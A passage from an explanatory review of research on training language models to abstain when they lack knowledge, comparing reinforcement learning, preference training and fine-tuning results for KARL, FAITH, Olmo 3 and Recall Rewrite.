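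KARL may answer more partly because it treats lucky guesses as knowledge. In the earlier birthplace example, if the model attempts each question eight times and guesses London 20% of the time, at least one attempt will be right for about 83% of the strangers who come from London. Including strangers from the other places, about 144 of the 400 would get at least one right answer. Training would then penalize "I don't know" for these people, even though the model could only guess their birthplaces.

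A model can also get stuck at the other extreme. When the researchers used only the right-or-wrong reward in KARL's first stage, Llama stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage couldn't bring abstention back, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces. Jha and colleagues had the same problem with mathematics questions. Granite almost never declined them before training, and it still declined none after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. Starting with SFT on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know" made it decline 39% of the questions. The share it got wrong fell from 34% to 26%, but the share it got right fell from 66% to 35%. (The abstention reward also differed, at −0.5.)

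### New subjects

A developer can't reward a model on every subject, so training needs to carry over to new ones. In the *KARL* experiments, reinforcement learning carried over better than training with "I don't know" labels. Llama originally answered 82% of the ARC questions correctly. After training with the labels, it declined 88% of the questions. With KARL, its accuracy was 80% and its errors fell from 18% to 11%. The fixed three-way reward carried over less well than KARL, cutting Llama's accuracy by 17 points on BioASQ and 11 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems.

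The evidence for preference training is weaker. In an early approach from Tian and colleagues (2023), the model writes several answers and learns from pairs of them to prefer the one that scores higher for factual accuracy. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, point out that studies of this approach mostly tested models on the same kind of prompt used in training. They used DPO and four similar methods to train Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 2,700 pairs of the models' own biographies of famous people. In each pair, the preferred biography was the one with the higher FActScore.

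All but one of the methods made Llama 3's new biographies more accurate. Its accuracy barely rose on open-ended questions about other subjects, and fell on short factual questions and questions with false premises. The largest drop across all the experiments was 8.47%.

Yuan and colleagues considered that the training might have changed too little about how the models respond to other subjects, or might have taught them something harmful, such as being vague. They compared the tokens that Llama 2 favored before and after training. Fewer than a third as many tokens changed on the open-ended questions as on biographies, so they concluded that the training had changed too little. This explains why accuracy on the open-ended questions barely rose. It is a weaker explanation for the two kinds of question where accuracy fell, because they didn't make the same comparison for those.

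Their solution was to add pairs about single facts. They asked the model several times whether a claim from one of the biographies was true, and kept the claims that it judged correctly only some of the time. Each pair consisted of a correct judgment and an incorrect one. Adding about 2,000 of these pairs improved performance by an average of 3.45% across biographies and other subjects.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tried to give the model more information about what it knows. They sampled six answers to each training question and sorted the questions into four groups by whether any answer was right and whether the answers agreed in meaning. The prompt then described the model's state of knowledge in words. After SFT with these prompts came reinforcement learning with the reward

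reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, plus a bonus or penalty for the state of knowledge

The state of knowledge is a property of the question, so the second term in this formula is the same whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. The term therefore cancels out of the threshold for answering. That threshold stays at zero, so the reward gives the model no incentive to abstain.

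Reinforcement learning added little, which fits this analysis. Truthfulness here means the share of all questions that the model either knew and answered correctly or didn't know and declined. The table gives results without the full method's retrieval step.

| Model and training | Truthfulness, three training datasets | Truthfulness, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary SFT | 38.2% | 31.2% |
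| Llama 3 8B, SFT with states of knowledge | 44.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning added | 45.7% | 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary SFT | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B, SFT with states of knowledge | 44.8% | 41.8% |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning added | 45.2% | 38.7% |

Most of the improvement came from SFT with descriptions of what the model knew. For Mistral, reinforcement learning undid about 3 of the 7 points that SFT had gained on the new dataset.

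### Olmo 3 and Recall Rewrite

The studies above add one kind of training to a model and test the result. Olmo 3's developers published the model after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so researchers can follow a complete assistant through each stage. Becker and colleagues compared these versions with two models they trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model using SFT alone. One was trained on the crowd-written answers, and the other on the Recall Rewrite version of those answers, which removes claims that the base model can't recall.

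| Model | WildHalu FActScore | Biography FActScore | Biographies declined (of 500) | Supported biography claims | Unsupported biography claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 75.6% | 34.7% | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 76.5% | 66.3% | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 |
| Olmo 3 after reinforcement learning | 78.4% | 72.4% | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 |
| SFT on crowd-written answers | 75.8% | 35.2% | 3 | 5,347 | 9,000 |
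| SFT on Recall Rewrite answers | 82.5% | 56.6% | 120 | 3,730 | 4,200 |

Recall Rewrite did better than the final Olmo 3 model on WildHalu and worse on biographies. When refusals are left out of the average, Recall Rewrite still leads by 81% to 77% on WildHalu, and the final Olmo 3 model still leads by 49% to 43% on biographies. On biographies, the final Olmo 3 model also made about 1,100 more supported claims than the Recall Rewrite model and only about 400 more unsupported ones.

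The biggest change in the biographies came with DPO, when the number of declined requests rose from 9 to 200. Unsupported claims fell by about 40%, and supported claims increased. A larger Qwen model had written the preferred answers in many of the DPO pairs, so a model can become more accurate on biographies even when its preferred answers aren't restricted to what it knows. This result doesn't refute the argument against ungrounded answers, because nobody has measured how many unknown facts the preferred answers contained or trained a version without them.

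Reinforcement learning didn't stop Olmo 3 from declining to answer, whereas the right-or-wrong reward in *TruthRL* and *KARL* did stop models from declining. One possible reason is that those studies rewarded correct answers to factual questions, which a model can sometimes get right by guessing. Rewards based on automatic checks of tasks such as mathematics problems would do less to encourage guessing about people's lives.

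Developers could also train a model on Recall Rewrite answers first, then apply DPO and reinforcement learning. Becker and colleagues left open whether the gains would add up, but their results for the smaller Qwen model suggest that later stages can add a lot. SFT on Tülu 3's roughly one million examples gave Qwen3-4B-Base a biography FActScore of only 33.3%, about the same as SFT on the roughly 3,500 crowd-written answers. Alibaba's finished assistant of the same size scored 79.3%, compared with 76.4% for the Recall Rewrite model. The two declined almost the same number of biographies, 243 and 252, but Alibaba's model made 6,100 supported claims and the Recall Rewrite model made 2,561. Alibaba hasn't released its training data or the versions between stages, so the source of the difference is unknown.
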